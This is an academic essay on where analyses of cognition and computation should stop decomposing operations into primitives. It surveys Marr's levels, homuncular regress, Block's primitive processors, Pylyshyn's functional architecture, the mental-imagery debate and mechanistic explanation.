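# Where to Stop Decomposing a Mind or a Computation into Simpler Operations

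## Levels of description and the need for a stopping rule

In cognitive science, one standard way to explain an ability such as perception, memory, reasoning or language use is to break it into simpler operations on information, and then to break those into simpler ones still. At some point the explanation has to move to the physiology of nerve cells or, for a computer, to electronics. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where that point is, and some doubt that there is a single right one. Researchers who take artificial neural networks apart to see how they work must also decide when the parts are small enough to stop.

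Searching one's memory is a convenient example. Suppose that someone is holding the digits 4, 7, 2 and 9 in mind and has to say whether 2 is among them. A level of description is a vocabulary of states and operations in which one can describe a system, more or less finely. At a coarse level, this person performs one operation: look for a target, T, in a list, L. The psychologists Palmer and Kimchi, in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition* (1986), recast that one operation as four. One retrieves the next element, E, from the list. Another computes how similar E is to T, and a third checks whether the similarity exceeds some critical value. The last controls what happens next: if the similarity is high enough, return a positive answer, and otherwise go back to the start. With the digits above, the loop fails on 4 and on 7 and succeeds on 2. (As Palmer and Kimchi write it, the loop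 has no step for running out of list, so it could never return a "no". A working version would need at least one more operation.)

None of the four operations is itself a search; the system searches only because of how they are arranged. Retrieval only fetches an item, and comparison gives a degree of similarity whether or not it is part of a search. Palmer and Kimchi therefore call search an emergent property, and find this no more mysterious than the fact that a large collection of molecules can be a liquid or a gas though a single molecule is neither. They add that, strictly, one should speak of a search only at the higher level. So someone who had only the finer description and went through it box by box could wrongly conclude that the system does not search.

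Palmer and Kimchi tried to state the assumptions that psychologists of the "information processing" school took for granted, and their vocabulary is useful well beyond that school. An informational description of an event gives its input information, the operation performed on that input, and the output information. Recursive decomposition replaces one such operation with an organised set of simpler ones, each with its own input, operation and output, and then decomposes each of those in the same way. In physical embodiment, or implementation, states of the physical system carry the information and changes of state carry out the operations. When the person in the example retrieves the 7, some state of the brain carries the information that the current item is a 7.

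The scheme's weak point is the word "information", which Palmer and Kimchi concede they cannot define rigorously. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information is measured by how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty, whereas psychologists usually use the word to mean what the message is about.

Recursive decomposition also has no natural end. Its products are operations of the same general kind as the thing it started with, so it applies to them too. Comparing E with T might consist of comparing their visual features one at a time. Comparing one feature might consist of reading two values and subtracting, and subtracting has steps of its own. Palmer and Kimchi accept that without a stopping rule, a criterion for deciding which operations count as primitives, this could in principle go on for ever. A primitive is an operation that a given analysis does not break down further.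 They left the criterion vague on purpose, because they saw their colleagues doing different things:

- Some theorists choose a set of simple, well-understood operations in advance and stop when they reach them ("software primitives"); Ned Block's "primitive processors" and Zenon Pylyshyn's "functional architecture" are more exact relatives of this idea.
- Others stop when their operations match what known physical parts do, much as a physics student with a sealed box stops at resistors and capacitors ("hardware primitives").
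- Many, perhaps most, do not worry about it, and work well above any bottom level.

A theorist can reasonably ignore the question of where to stop decomposing until somebody writes a simulation. A program that simulates memory search can be described in terms of retrieving and comparing, the statements of its programming language, or the elementary logical operations that the processor executes. Almost nobody would offer the processor's operations as a theory of human memory. The programmer may also have needed tricks that belong to no theory, such as code that mimics parallel processes on a serial machine. Palmer and Kimchi argue that the theorist therefore has to draw a line across the hierarchy. Components above the line are claims about the mind, and everything below it is detail about getting the computer to run. The code does not determine where the line goes, so two psychologists could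 share one working program and hold different theories of memory.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr made the best-known attempt to order this hierarchy. He separates what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. His example is a cash register. At the first level, it adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. At the second level, the designer might choose Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when necessary. The hardware might be notched wheels or transistors.

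A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register. This is an example of multiple realizability, the possibility that physically different systems perform the same operation. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman ran an unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe on a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set. Information can also take different physical forms. In Palmer and Kimchi's example, one lantern signalled to Paul Revere that British troops were arriving by land, and two that they were arriving by sea. Coloured lights or cannon shots would have worked equally well if both parties had agreed on the code.

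Multiple realizability is a large part of the case for explaining anything above the level of physics. A person can predict a computer's answer to an arithmetic problem without knowing anything about semiconductors. McClamrock (1991) adds in *Marr's Three Levels* that it matters little whether anyone has built the alternative versions, as long as the explanation would hold whichever one was running.

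An algorithm can be stated at many levels of detail, so Marr's boundary between algorithm and hardware doesn't settle where to stop decomposing. McClamrock's example is an instruction in the programming language Lisp that fetches the first item on a list of students. Within the Lisp program this instruction is a primitive, and the program is compatible with any way of storing lists in memory. But a routine of machine instructions carries it out, and that routine is also an algorithm, with its own representations and steps. A program's primitives may therefore be implemented by another program (a "virtual machine") rather than directly by hardware.

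McClamrock concludes that the number of algorithmic levels in a system is an empirical matter. It could be zero, and in an ordinary computer it is far more than one. On this reading, Marr's scheme is a set of questions to ask about every level: how it is structured, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what implements its primitives. That seems right, and it means that the scheme alone cannot identify the last level.

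Multiple realizability does not identify the level at which to stop either, because every level is multiply realizable. The same Lisp program runs on different processors, and engineers can build the same processor design from different circuits and the same logic gate from different materials.

McClamrock also finds that the usual step down a level combines two changes, a move to smaller parts and a move away from context. Suppose that a processor stores the contents of a register in memory. At one place in a program this sets the carry digit from the last addition, and at another it adds a letter to a line of text. Redescribing "set the carry digit" as "store the register" drops the context without dividing the operation into smaller parts. The same can happen in psychology, where switching from describing numbers to describing the symbols that stand for them can look like a deeper analysis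 even though it divides nothing.

Marr's 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels rather than his later three. The extra level, between the algorithm and the hardware, is where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Levelling the Field* also adds a level, the system's architecture, which it distinguishes from both algorithm and implementation. Both additions fall at the boundary between algorithm and implementation, which is the hardest to draw. When Marr asked in *Vision* whether the levels are independent, he answered "not really", because the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. He expected nervous tissue to suit parallel algorithms and the digital computers of his day to suit serial ones.

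Artificial neural networks raise the same difficulty. A unit is a computing element, a weight is a number giving the strength of the connection between two units, and an activation is a unit's value for a given input. In the simplest arrangement, the units form layers, each feeding the next. If two units with activations 3 and 2 feed a third through weights of 1 and −0.5, the third receives 3 − 1 = 2, and a fixed rule, its activation function, turns that sum into its own activation. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that all of these parts can be defined mathematically, without psychological terms, which makes them natural candidates for a bottom level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to the networks behind chatbots and place units and weights at the level of implementation.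 But the computer uses still finer operations to multiply each activation by a weight.

### The little man in the head

Decomposition also faces an older objection, that it explains nothing. If a person recognises the 2 because something in the head recognises it, that inner recogniser needs explaining too, and putting another one inside it only repeats the problem. Such an inner agent is traditionally called a homunculus, or little man. Gilbert Ryle pressed the objection in 1949 against theories that trace intelligent behaviour to inner mental rules. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls the result "Ryle's regress" and pairs it with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's complaint that a psychologist who attributes behaviour to a mental event still has to explain the event.

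Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, answers the objection by conditionally accepting the little man. In his deliberately silly example, a person ties shoes because a little man in the head consults a book of instructions on tying shoes. Fodor argues that the instructions explain how the person ties shoes, and that the little man temporarily stands in for whatever faculties apply them. By mentioning him, psychologists openly admit that they cannot yet specify those faculties.

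A stand-in is harmless only if something eventually replaces it, and Daniel Dennett described how that might happen. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes his 1978 example of a programmer who wants a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer first divides it into evaluators, rememberers, overseers and the like, which are plainly homunculi. The programmer then breaks each one into smaller and less clever homunculi, until the last of them need only pick the larger of two numbers when told to, which a machine can do. The decision step in the memory search, which checks whether a similarity exceeds a critical value, is already about that simple.

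The philosopher Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), reached a similar position using the example of an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in an organised order. Cummins calls this kind of explanation the analytical strategy, and contrasts it with bringing a behaviour under a general law. For example, Archimedes' principle and the ratio of an object's mass to its volume are enough to explain why the object rises when released under water, and no component of the object has the task of rising. Ideally, Cummins says, scientists press the analytical strategy "until pure physiology takes over", that is, until general laws can explain the remaining capacities.

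Both replies depend on each step producing simpler operations. Palmer and Kimchi think that decomposition moves complexity out of the boxes of a flow diagram and into the arrows between them, where the theorist can see it. Checking this would require one measure of the complexity of an operation and another for the arrangement, but they admit that no such measures were in use and that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever suggested any. Psychologists relied instead on feeling that they understood more after a decomposition than before, and that feeling can mislead them. In the memory search, comparing two items looks easier than searching the list if the items are digits, but if they are remembered faces, the comparison could be most of the problem, and the flow diagram would have moved very little of the complexity into the arrows.

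Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* (2018), denies that the parts have to be less clever than the whole. Scientists often ascribe the same activity to a whole and to its parts. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody finds the repetition empty. Figdor sees the same practice in psychology. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1981 work on learning used one model to ascribe prediction to whole animals, and they suggested that it might also apply to assemblies of neurons. Figdor thinks rotation is unmysterious because it is familiar and because equations determine when something is rotating. Mathematical models of decision-making are beginning to provide similar criteria for mental activities.

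Figdor's examples count against the rule that every step down must reach something stupider. They count less against the demand that the analysis end somewhere, because the equations, rather than the repetition, remove the mystery. This is close to what Cummins asked for at the lowest level of analysis.

Dennett has also revised the picture, though in a different direction. By 2008 he thought he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. He still held that a machine could replace a single neuron, but he had come to see neurons as living cells that compete for energy and raw materials, unlike the evenly powered adders in a computer. He thought this competition helps to explain how emotions work. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that the change exposes a tension in Dennett's position that may even call into question whether current cognitive neuroscience is a reliable way to find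 the mind's neural machinery.

Even without that revision, the reply to the regress is a poor stopping rule. A machine can pick the larger of two numbers, but a machine can also run the whole memory search, so Dennett's test would allow the analysis to stop without decomposing the search at all. Cummins's test requires much more decomposition. An adder on a chip must still be divided into logic gates, and the gates into transistors, before the general laws of electricity alone can explain how it works. A psychologist who wants to stop at "compare two items" needs some other reason to do so.

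## The view that analysis stops at the architecture's basic operations

One such reason would be that comparison is among the mind's basic operations, as certain commands are basic to a programming language. The psychologist could then stop at comparison, because no simpler mental operations carry it out and physiology has to explain how it happens. If this view is right, psychology has a bottom level of its own, and psychologists can look for it by studying how people think and behave.

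Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of simulating thought on computers, simply chose a bottom level. Their *Human Problem Solving* (1972) relies on a fixed set of elementary information processes, such as comparing symbols and storing them. Together these are as powerful as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. Palmer and Kimchi credit this approach with letting the theorist know exactly when to stop. But many different sets of operations are equally powerful, and they can lead to different analyses of the same behaviour. A theorist who picks the wrong set will therefore have the wrong theory, even if the program runs well.

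Newell and Simon also considered how large an operation should be in a model of people who think aloud while solving puzzles. If the operations are too large, the real problem-solving may happen inside them, and the model is superficial. If they are too small, the person's choices look capricious because the fine description leaves out the plan that determines them. An operation can therefore be as complex as the theorist likes, as long as it does not itself solve a problem. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) complains that this criterion helps only someone who already knows which processes are problem-solving.

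### Primitive processors

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block counts a processor as primitive if cognitive science has to explain what it does but not how it works. This criterion does not depend on any particular list of operations.

His example begins with a machine that multiplies by repeated addition. It has three registers, or storage places. M and N hold the two numbers to be multiplied, and A will hold the answer. The machine first puts 0 in A, then checks whether N contains 0. If so, it stops. If not, it subtracts 1 from N, adds the number in M to A, and checks N again. With 3 in M and 2 in N, it adds 3 to A twice and stops with 0 in N and 6 in A.

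This program explains multiplication in terms of addition, subtracting 1, setting a register to 0 and checking for 0. Addition has simpler parts too. Block's adder, simplified to handle single digits, works in binary notation, where 10 stands for two. It sends both digits to an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and to an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. The AND gate supplies the left digit of the answer and the exclusive-or gate the right.

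| Digits to add | AND gate (left digit) | Exclusive-or gate (right digit) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

For 1 + 1, the exclusive-or gate outputs 0 because its inputs are the same, and the AND gate outputs 1, which is the carry digit.

The next question is how an AND gate works. In Block's electrical version, a circuit has two switches, and both must be closed to power an electromagnet that pulls a third switch shut. In another version, a leashed cat can see up to two mice. If both are out, the cat strains hard enough to lift a small gate, which lets a third mouse reach some cheese. Both mechanisms can be explained, but in terms of magnetism or the habits of cats, and a cognitive scientist can leave those explanations to others.

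For that reason, Block treats two primitive processors as computationally equivalent if they would give the same output for every input. The electromagnet and the cat differ only in ways that cognitive science ignores. But two multipliers can always give the same answers by different steps, and cognitive scientists want to know those steps. For example, one multiplier might convert its decimal inputs to binary, calculate in binary and convert the answer back, while another calculates in decimal throughout. So Block says that behaviourism, which characterises a thing purely by how it responds, is true of primitive processors and of no other computational devices.

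The criterion is harder to apply when the gates are unusual. Block imagines an adder in which each gate is a person, or a whole computer with its own multipliers, adders and ordinary gates. The adder's diagram has not changed, and each gate responds exactly as before, but Block says the real primitives are now the ordinary gates inside the component computers. This seems right, because a program now does the work of each gate. But it means that nobody can tell whether a part is primitive just from what it does, so a cognitive scientist has to find out roughly how the part works before deciding that somebody else should explain it.

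The same thing happens in less wasteful machines. An engineer can build an exclusive-or gate from four NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. This exclusive-or gate can itself be explained computationally, so the analysis would have to go down another level, even though Block expects the adder's gates to be primitive if they are "made in the usual way".

Block concedes that the border between primitive operations and what lies below them is fuzzy. This is also the border between cognitive science and a science such as electronics or physiology, and the border between chemistry and physics is fuzzy too. The fuzziness is tolerable. It would be worse if cognitive science were defined as the study of the operations above the primitives, because defining a primitive as an operation that cognitive science does not explain would then be circular.

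Block's criterion is not circular for computers, because their engineers already know which explanations mention voltages and which mention programs, but nobody has the equivalent knowledge about the brain. Two psychologists who disagree about whether comparing faces is primitive will also disagree about whether it is their job to explain it. They cannot use the criterion to settle the question without some independent sign that an operation calls for a cognitive explanation.

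### Functional architecture and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn tried to supply a stopping point for analysis with his notion of functional architecture, the set of fixed basic operations and resources with which a cognitive system computes. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* quotes his comparison of specifying an architecture to providing a manual for a programming language. The methods people use for particular tasks are then like programs in that language.

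Pylyshyn wanted models of the mind to be strongly equivalent to the people they describe. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also runs the same algorithm on the same architecture. The two requirements are linked because an algorithm consists of basic steps, and the architecture determines which steps are basic.

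The memory search from the previous section shows the difference. Palmer and Kimchi's loop stops as soon as it finds a match. With four digits in memory, and the target equally likely to be in each position, it makes an average of 2.5 comparisons before answering "yes". With the missing step added, it would make four before answering "no". A system that always searched the whole list would give the same answers but make four comparisons either way. So as lists get longer, the time for "yes" should rise half as steeply as the time for "no" if the search stops at a match, and just as steeply if it always covers the whole list. In Saul Sternberg's experiments of the 1960s, the two times rose equally steeply, which suggested that people search the whole list, though other kinds of models can produce the same reaction times. If people do search the whole list, Palmer and Kimchi's loop is only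 weakly equivalent to a person.

Pylyshyn turned this kind of evidence into a test of whether an operation is primitive, based on how the time it takes changes with its input. Some computers can look up a symbol in a table in about the same number of steps however long the table is. On a Turing machine, which stores everything on one long tape, mimicking the same procedure would take a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of entries, so doubling the table would quadruple the number of steps. Merging a fixed sequence of steps into one bigger step doesn't affect this pattern, but merging a loop does if the input determines how often the loop runs. Block's multiplier runs its loop N times, so multiplication is not a primitive of that machine. Searching a list is not primitive either if longer lists take longer to search.

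Comparing two items passes this test only if it takes the same time whichever items are compared, so comparison could be a primitive operation for digits but a longer process for faces.

Reaction times are the usual evidence, but they are indirect. A computer may take longer to run the same program because the arm of its disk drive has farther to travel. Using times to count steps therefore requires assuming that more steps take more time, an assumption Pylyshyn defends by pointing to cases where other methods lead to the same conclusions. Psychologists also commonly assume that regularities of about 20 to 100 milliseconds per operation come from the architecture. But people can follow a procedure that imitates a different architecture, including its timing, so even regular times might reflect something they are choosing to do.

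*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects more generally that timing and similar evidence cannot favour one computational model over another unless each kind of state in the model corresponds to a kind of brain state. This requirement is hard to reconcile with multiple realizability. Pylyshyn needs only the weaker assumption that the brain events carrying out a given basic operation all take about the same time. He thinks this is plausible but accepts that it is an empirical question. So even on his account, psychologists who use reaction times to find the bottom level are relying on a fact about the brain.

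Pylyshyn's other test, which he considers more fundamental, is whether a function is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that purely cognitive factors such as goals, beliefs and inferences cannot influence it (Pylyshyn, 1980, *Computation and cognition*). Perceptual illusions are one example. When arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, measuring the lines does not make them look equal (Pylyshyn, 1999, *Is vision continuous with cognition?*). Deciding what caused a noise outside the window, by contrast, is penetrable. Someone who learns that the neighbours are moving house will at once explain the noise differently, in a way that makes sense given the new information.

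Psychologists explain how a change in someone's beliefs changes that person's behaviour by describing how the same basic operations act on different representations. This requires the architecture to be impenetrable. If the basic operations changed to suit the new beliefs, that change would need a cognitive explanation too, and the analysis would have to continue. This helps to specify Block's criterion, because "How does it work?" is still a question for cognitive science if the answer has to mention what the person knows or is trying to do.

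Both tests can rule out a bad place to stop by showing that an operation is not primitive, but they don't provide a stopping rule. Passing them does not show that an operation is primitive, because someone may still find smaller steps inside it. For example, children's subtraction mistakes look random and careless, but John Seely Brown and his colleagues could account for them systematically only by postulating many detailed rules and subprocesses. The two tests may also pick out different levels. Pylyshyn says that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being primitive, and that the notion is relative to a theory.

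### Mental rotation and image scanning

The best-known use of these tests was in a long dispute about mental images. In experiments on mental rotation, people see two figures and say whether they have the same shape. The further they would have to turn one figure to match the other, the longer they take. In experiments on image scanning, people imagine a picture they have memorised and shift their attention from one place on it to another. They take longer when the places are further apart. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn proposed that a mental image is laid out like a picture in a "visual buffer", where a "mind's eye" can examine it. A theory like this makes it natural to regard rotating and scanning as part of the architecture.

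One of Pylyshyn's two arguments against treating mental rotation as a basic operation was about complexity. In *What has language to do with perception?* (1978), he notes that the speed of mental rotation depends on the figure, the item people compare it with and the task in general. Kosslyn's side can explain why larger angles take longer, since the basic operation could be a small turn that people repeat. But such an operation should turn every figure at the same speed. If the speed varies, people may be doing something more piecemeal, and "rotation" would describe only the result.

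The other argument was about belief. In his main paper on the imagery debate, Pylyshyn reports that different instructions or small changes to the task can greatly alter the results for both rotation and scanning, in ways that people's beliefs and goals explain. He argues that people asked to scan an image take this as a request to imagine seeing the scan happen. They know that covering a longer distance takes longer, so they take longer. Similarly, people may imagine an object moving slowly if they think of it as very heavy. Pylyshyn calls this knowledge tacit because people need not be aware of using it.

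Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, compares these experiments to studying a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain sequence of pulses. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", though an engineer might look for the cause in the wiring. If the box sent words from a language with different spelling, the regularity would change even though the wiring stayed the same.

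Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge does not fully explain the findings, if it explains them at all. They also thought that knowledge about the brain was crucial for settling the debate, and that it was unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn was offering instead. In a further exchange, Pylyshyn denied that the pattern of activity in the cortex is a spatial map of properties such as the size of an imagined object. He had already admitted that he did not really believe imagery was just like other reasoning, but he argued that nobody had yet said how it differs without creating serious problems for their account.

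The evidence from instructions shows that the times in a scanning experiment need not come from a fixed scanning operation, but it is weaker evidence that no such operation exists. People might have one and use it in some tasks, while in others they merely imagine how long a movement would take. Pylyshyn recognises that experimenters observe the behaviour of a whole person, which beliefs influence, and have to work out which component the beliefs affected. The supposed primitive may have stayed the same while something else changed, or people may not have used it at all under one set of instructions. Pylyshyn replies that every test of an information-processing model has this problem, and that psychologists have developed methods for separating stages of processing. That is fair, but it means the test can be no more reliable than the theory of which stages there are.

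### Indirect influence, practice and early vision

Critics of the 1980 paper also found the test too easy to fail. Fear of an imminent threat speeds up the heart, and worry can upset digestion. People can also learn to control their heart rate to some extent by watching a display of their own bodily signals, a technique called biofeedback. The test would then imply that the heart and the stomach are reasoning, which is absurd.

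Pylyshyn answers with the case of someone whose stomach produces acid because they have heard that the tax authorities will audit their accounts. The same belief would not worry a person who had kept perfect records, or who thought the authorities gave prizes for the best-kept books. So the belief must first lead, by inference, to some other mental state, such as the expectation of a fine, and only that state acts on the stomach. The inference is penetrable, but digestion itself is not. A full explanation has to cover how acid affects digestion, which beliefs lead to the troubling state, and how that state is connected to the acid.

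He makes the same distinction for a robot that can replace its own faulty chips. The robot's program explains the decision to replace a chip but not which chip was in the storage bin, and the new architecture depends on both.

The philosopher Georges Rey observed that people can deliberately interfere with many things, including the reproductive cycle of chickens and, through brain surgery, their own minds. Rey agreed that these influences do not follow the right sort of path, but the worry is that a psychologist has to judge which paths do. Pylyshyn replies that psychologists make that judgement whenever they give someone instructions, because they assume that the instructions work through their meaning rather than, say, their loudness. He wants to use such clear cases to decide the unclear ones, as linguists use obviously grammatical sentences to work out the rules of a language. This answer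 works well for stomachs but helps less with mental images, where the two sides disagreed about which components the beliefs were affecting.

Practice poses a different challenge because it seems to create new primitives. A beginning typist looks for the letter *e* and then moves a finger to it, while a skilled typist does this as a single quick action. The action is also fairly impenetrable, since a skilled typist who is told that two keys have been swapped will keep hitting the old positions for a while.

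In 1978 Pylyshyn kept such "compiled skills" apart from the architecture. They can change gradually with learning, but the rest of the system has no access to their intermediate steps. By 1984 he accepted that practice could add basic operations to the architecture, much as a programmer can turn part of a program into an efficient subroutine. Drugs, illness and growing up can change it too. He insists only that new knowledge must not change it directly. Someone may practise because of what they believe, but the repetition is what changes the architecture.

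This answer is consistent, but it implies that no single list of basic operations applies to everybody. An analysis of typing would stop at a different place for a beginner than for an expert, and perhaps for the same person a year later.

The hardest case comes from Pylyshyn's own later work on vision. He argues that early vision, the part of seeing that works out the shapes and positions of surfaces, is impenetrable. People's knowledge can direct their attention before this stage and help them recognise what they have seen after it, but it does not affect the stage itself. Yet early vision carries out complex computations, and how it interprets one part of a scene can depend on how it interprets another.

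In 1984 he had said that a single basic step from one representation to the next must not involve any intermediate representations. Early vision as a whole fails that condition, because it computes properties such as depth and motion in several stages. So an operation can be impenetrable without being primitive. A psychologist who studies reasoning can treat early vision as a fixed component and consider only its output, but a vision scientist mainly wants to know how it works, and much of the answer is computational.

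## The view that analysis stops at known physical parts

Pylyshyn looked for the mind's basic operations in people's behaviour, in how long they take and whether their beliefs make a difference. A theorist could instead start from the brain and stop decomposing only when each operation in the theory is performed by an identified physical part. This is Palmer and Kimchi's strategy of "hardware primitives".

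Palmer and Kimchi describe a physics student who has to work out the circuit inside a sealed box. The student already knows what kinds of component the box contains and how each behaves, so there is nothing left to decompose once every element of the student's circuit behaves like one of these components. The circuit may still be wrong, because the box could hold a small computer that imitates it. But Palmer and Kimchi point out that at least one description in terms of the components must be right.

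That guarantee is the strategy's main attraction. Newell and Simon could only hope that the operations they had chosen were enough to produce human thought, whereas the operations of a device's own parts must be enough to produce its behaviour, because they already do.

One drawback is that the physical parts may be much finer than anyone needs, just as a processor's operations are finer than most programmers need. If the brain is similar, a theory of memory search that described every step in terms of physical parts would be enormously complicated, and most of the complication would have nothing to do with searching.

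A more serious drawback is that psychologists don't know which parts of the brain correspond to resistors and transistors. The neuron is the obvious candidate, but Palmer and Kimchi thought the important units might be molecular processes at the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, or large assemblies of cells. In 1986 they knew of only a few cases in which an operation matched a known physiological structure well. These all pointed to the neuron, but most came from the early stages of vision, such as the processing of colour. Theorists who built models out of neuron-like elements also tended to work on perception. Theories of memory and problem-solving mostly relied on operations the theorist had chosen, because so little was known about the hardware.

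Varma recalls the "neural doctrine" of some vision scientists, who held that describing the activity of individual nerve cells is enough to understand what visual perception does. Marr replied by imagining that somebody found a "grandmother cell", which responds only to the sight of one's grandmother. He argued that we would then know that the cell exists, but not why, or how the brain constructs it from the outputs of other cells.

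### Functional analyses as sketches of mechanisms

Few defenders of the physical approach now say that psychologists should give up their flow diagrams. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that the diagrams are unfinished descriptions of mechanisms. A mechanism, in this literature, is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* sets out their argument, which runs as follows:

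1. Psychologists explain a capacity by functional analysis, that is, by breaking it into simpler capacities or into components that they identify only by what they do.
2. A functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism. It describes some of the mechanism's features and leaves gaps where others should go.
3. A sketch of a mechanism is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.
4. So psychological explanations are mechanistic explanations.

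Neuroscientists also explain capacities by describing mechanisms, so on this view psychology and neuroscience offer the same kind of explanation. In a blog post titled *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini further concludes that psychology is not autonomous, because it describes aspects of the same mechanisms.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. A psychologist's diagram of face recognition might include a box for storing the faces a person has seen. A neuroscientist would add that part of the fusiform face area, a brain region, does the storing. Piccinini and Craver argue that a smaller capacity is a genuine part of a larger one, rather than an arbitrary slice of it, only if specific components or configurations of components have that smaller capacity. The box therefore stands in for something neuroscientists still have to find, much as Fodor's little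 man stood in for faculties that psychologists could not yet specify.

*The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to the second premise but objects to the support given for it. Piccinini and Craver argue that psychologists ought to support their theories with facts about the brain, but this does not establish what those theories already are. Better evidence would be a record of psychologists gradually replacing the functional terms in their explanations with the names of neural structures. The premise also fits some analyses badly. Someone who explains the ability to follow a recipe by the abilities to read and to recognise ingredients is still describing abilities of the whole person, not of any component.

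Daniel Weiskopf rejects the premise more thoroughly. Mechanists rank models by how well they describe a system's real parts. On this ranking, as Weiskopf describes it in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), a simulation of vision in a high-level programming language is only a "how-possibly" model if nobody knows whether the visual system contains the parts and operations it describes. A "how-actually" model describes the real ones. Weiskopf thinks that a psychological model can capture the real causes of behaviour, and so explain it, even if its elements do not correspond to parts of the brain. Weiskopf's *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* adds that psychologists and neuroscientists use different primitives, explain different experimental results and test their models by different methods, so nobody should assume that the models will fit together neatly. Lawrence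 Shapiro (2017) also defends the autonomy of functional explanation, but without the usual appeal to multiple realizability.

If the same scattered cells retrieved an item from memory and then compared it with the target, no region of the brain would correspond to either box in Palmer and Kimchi's diagram. Psychologists could still use the diagram to predict what happens when the list gets longer or the items more alike.

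Piccinini and Craver can answer that "configurations of components" covers scattered cells too. But if any pattern of activity anywhere in the brain counts as a component, then almost everyone who believes that thinking happens in the brain is a mechanist, and the second premise barely constrains psychologists. If components must be parts that someone could identify independently, the scattered cells are a counterexample.

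Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates the claim that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation from the claim that it is only a sketch, unsatisfactory until someone fills it in. Only the second claim would require analysis to continue until it reaches identified parts, and it is much harder to defend. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that psychological explanations can have explanatory force even when nothing is known about the neurological details. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver against several objections but still sees a possible difference between functional analysis and mechanistic explanation, because functional analysis also involves the structure of the task. The two remain distinct if what makes something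 a task does not depend on the mechanism.

Barrett seems right about explanatory force, but the brain still matters as evidence. Several models can predict the same reaction times, as happened with Sternberg's experiments, and finding out what the cells do may be the only way to choose between them.

### Testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism

To fill in a sketch, researchers need a way to tell which parts belong in it, since a part of the brain can be active during a task without contributing to it. In the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does.

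Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections biologists have completely mapped. The worm backs up when something touches its head. To find out whether a sensory neuron called ALML is part of the mechanism, an experimenter can do three things:

- disable ALML, tap the worm's head and see whether the worm now fails to back up;
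- leave the head alone, stimulate ALML with an electric current and see whether the worm backs up anyway;
- tap the head and record from ALML, to see whether it fires as the worm backs up.

If all three come out positive, ALML passes.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the last experiment cannot be what the test requires. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing up, and a whole does not cause its own parts. Nobody can change the whole first and then see whether the parts change, because changing the whole already involves changing some of them.

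Craver and colleagues agree that wholes and parts do not cause each other, and they redescribe the experiments to avoid suggesting that they do. The experimenter intervenes on the tap, which starts the process, and observes the backward movement, which ends it. ALML belongs to the mechanism if it lies on the causal path between them. They also require the current to produce the same kind of firing as a tap, within an overlapping range, because a violent artificial jolt might move the worm in a way unrelated to its normal response.

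The revised test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism, but a part that fails the test may still belong. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of blood plasma by itself, so removing one may change nothing even though both are part of the mechanism. The same problem may arise with the worm, which has another sensory neuron for touch on the head, ALMR. If ALMR alone can make the worm back up, disabling ALML will have no effect.

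Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, regard this as a serious loss. In 2007 Craver had also used mutual manipulability to exclude things, such as the changes in blood flow that accompany mental tasks and that brain scanners detect. The revised test gives no grounds for excluding them. Baumgartner and Casini also complain that the revised test turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation, which Craver had set out to avoid. The first complaint is more troubling for someone trying to fill in a sketch, because most of what goes on in a brain during any task has to be left out.

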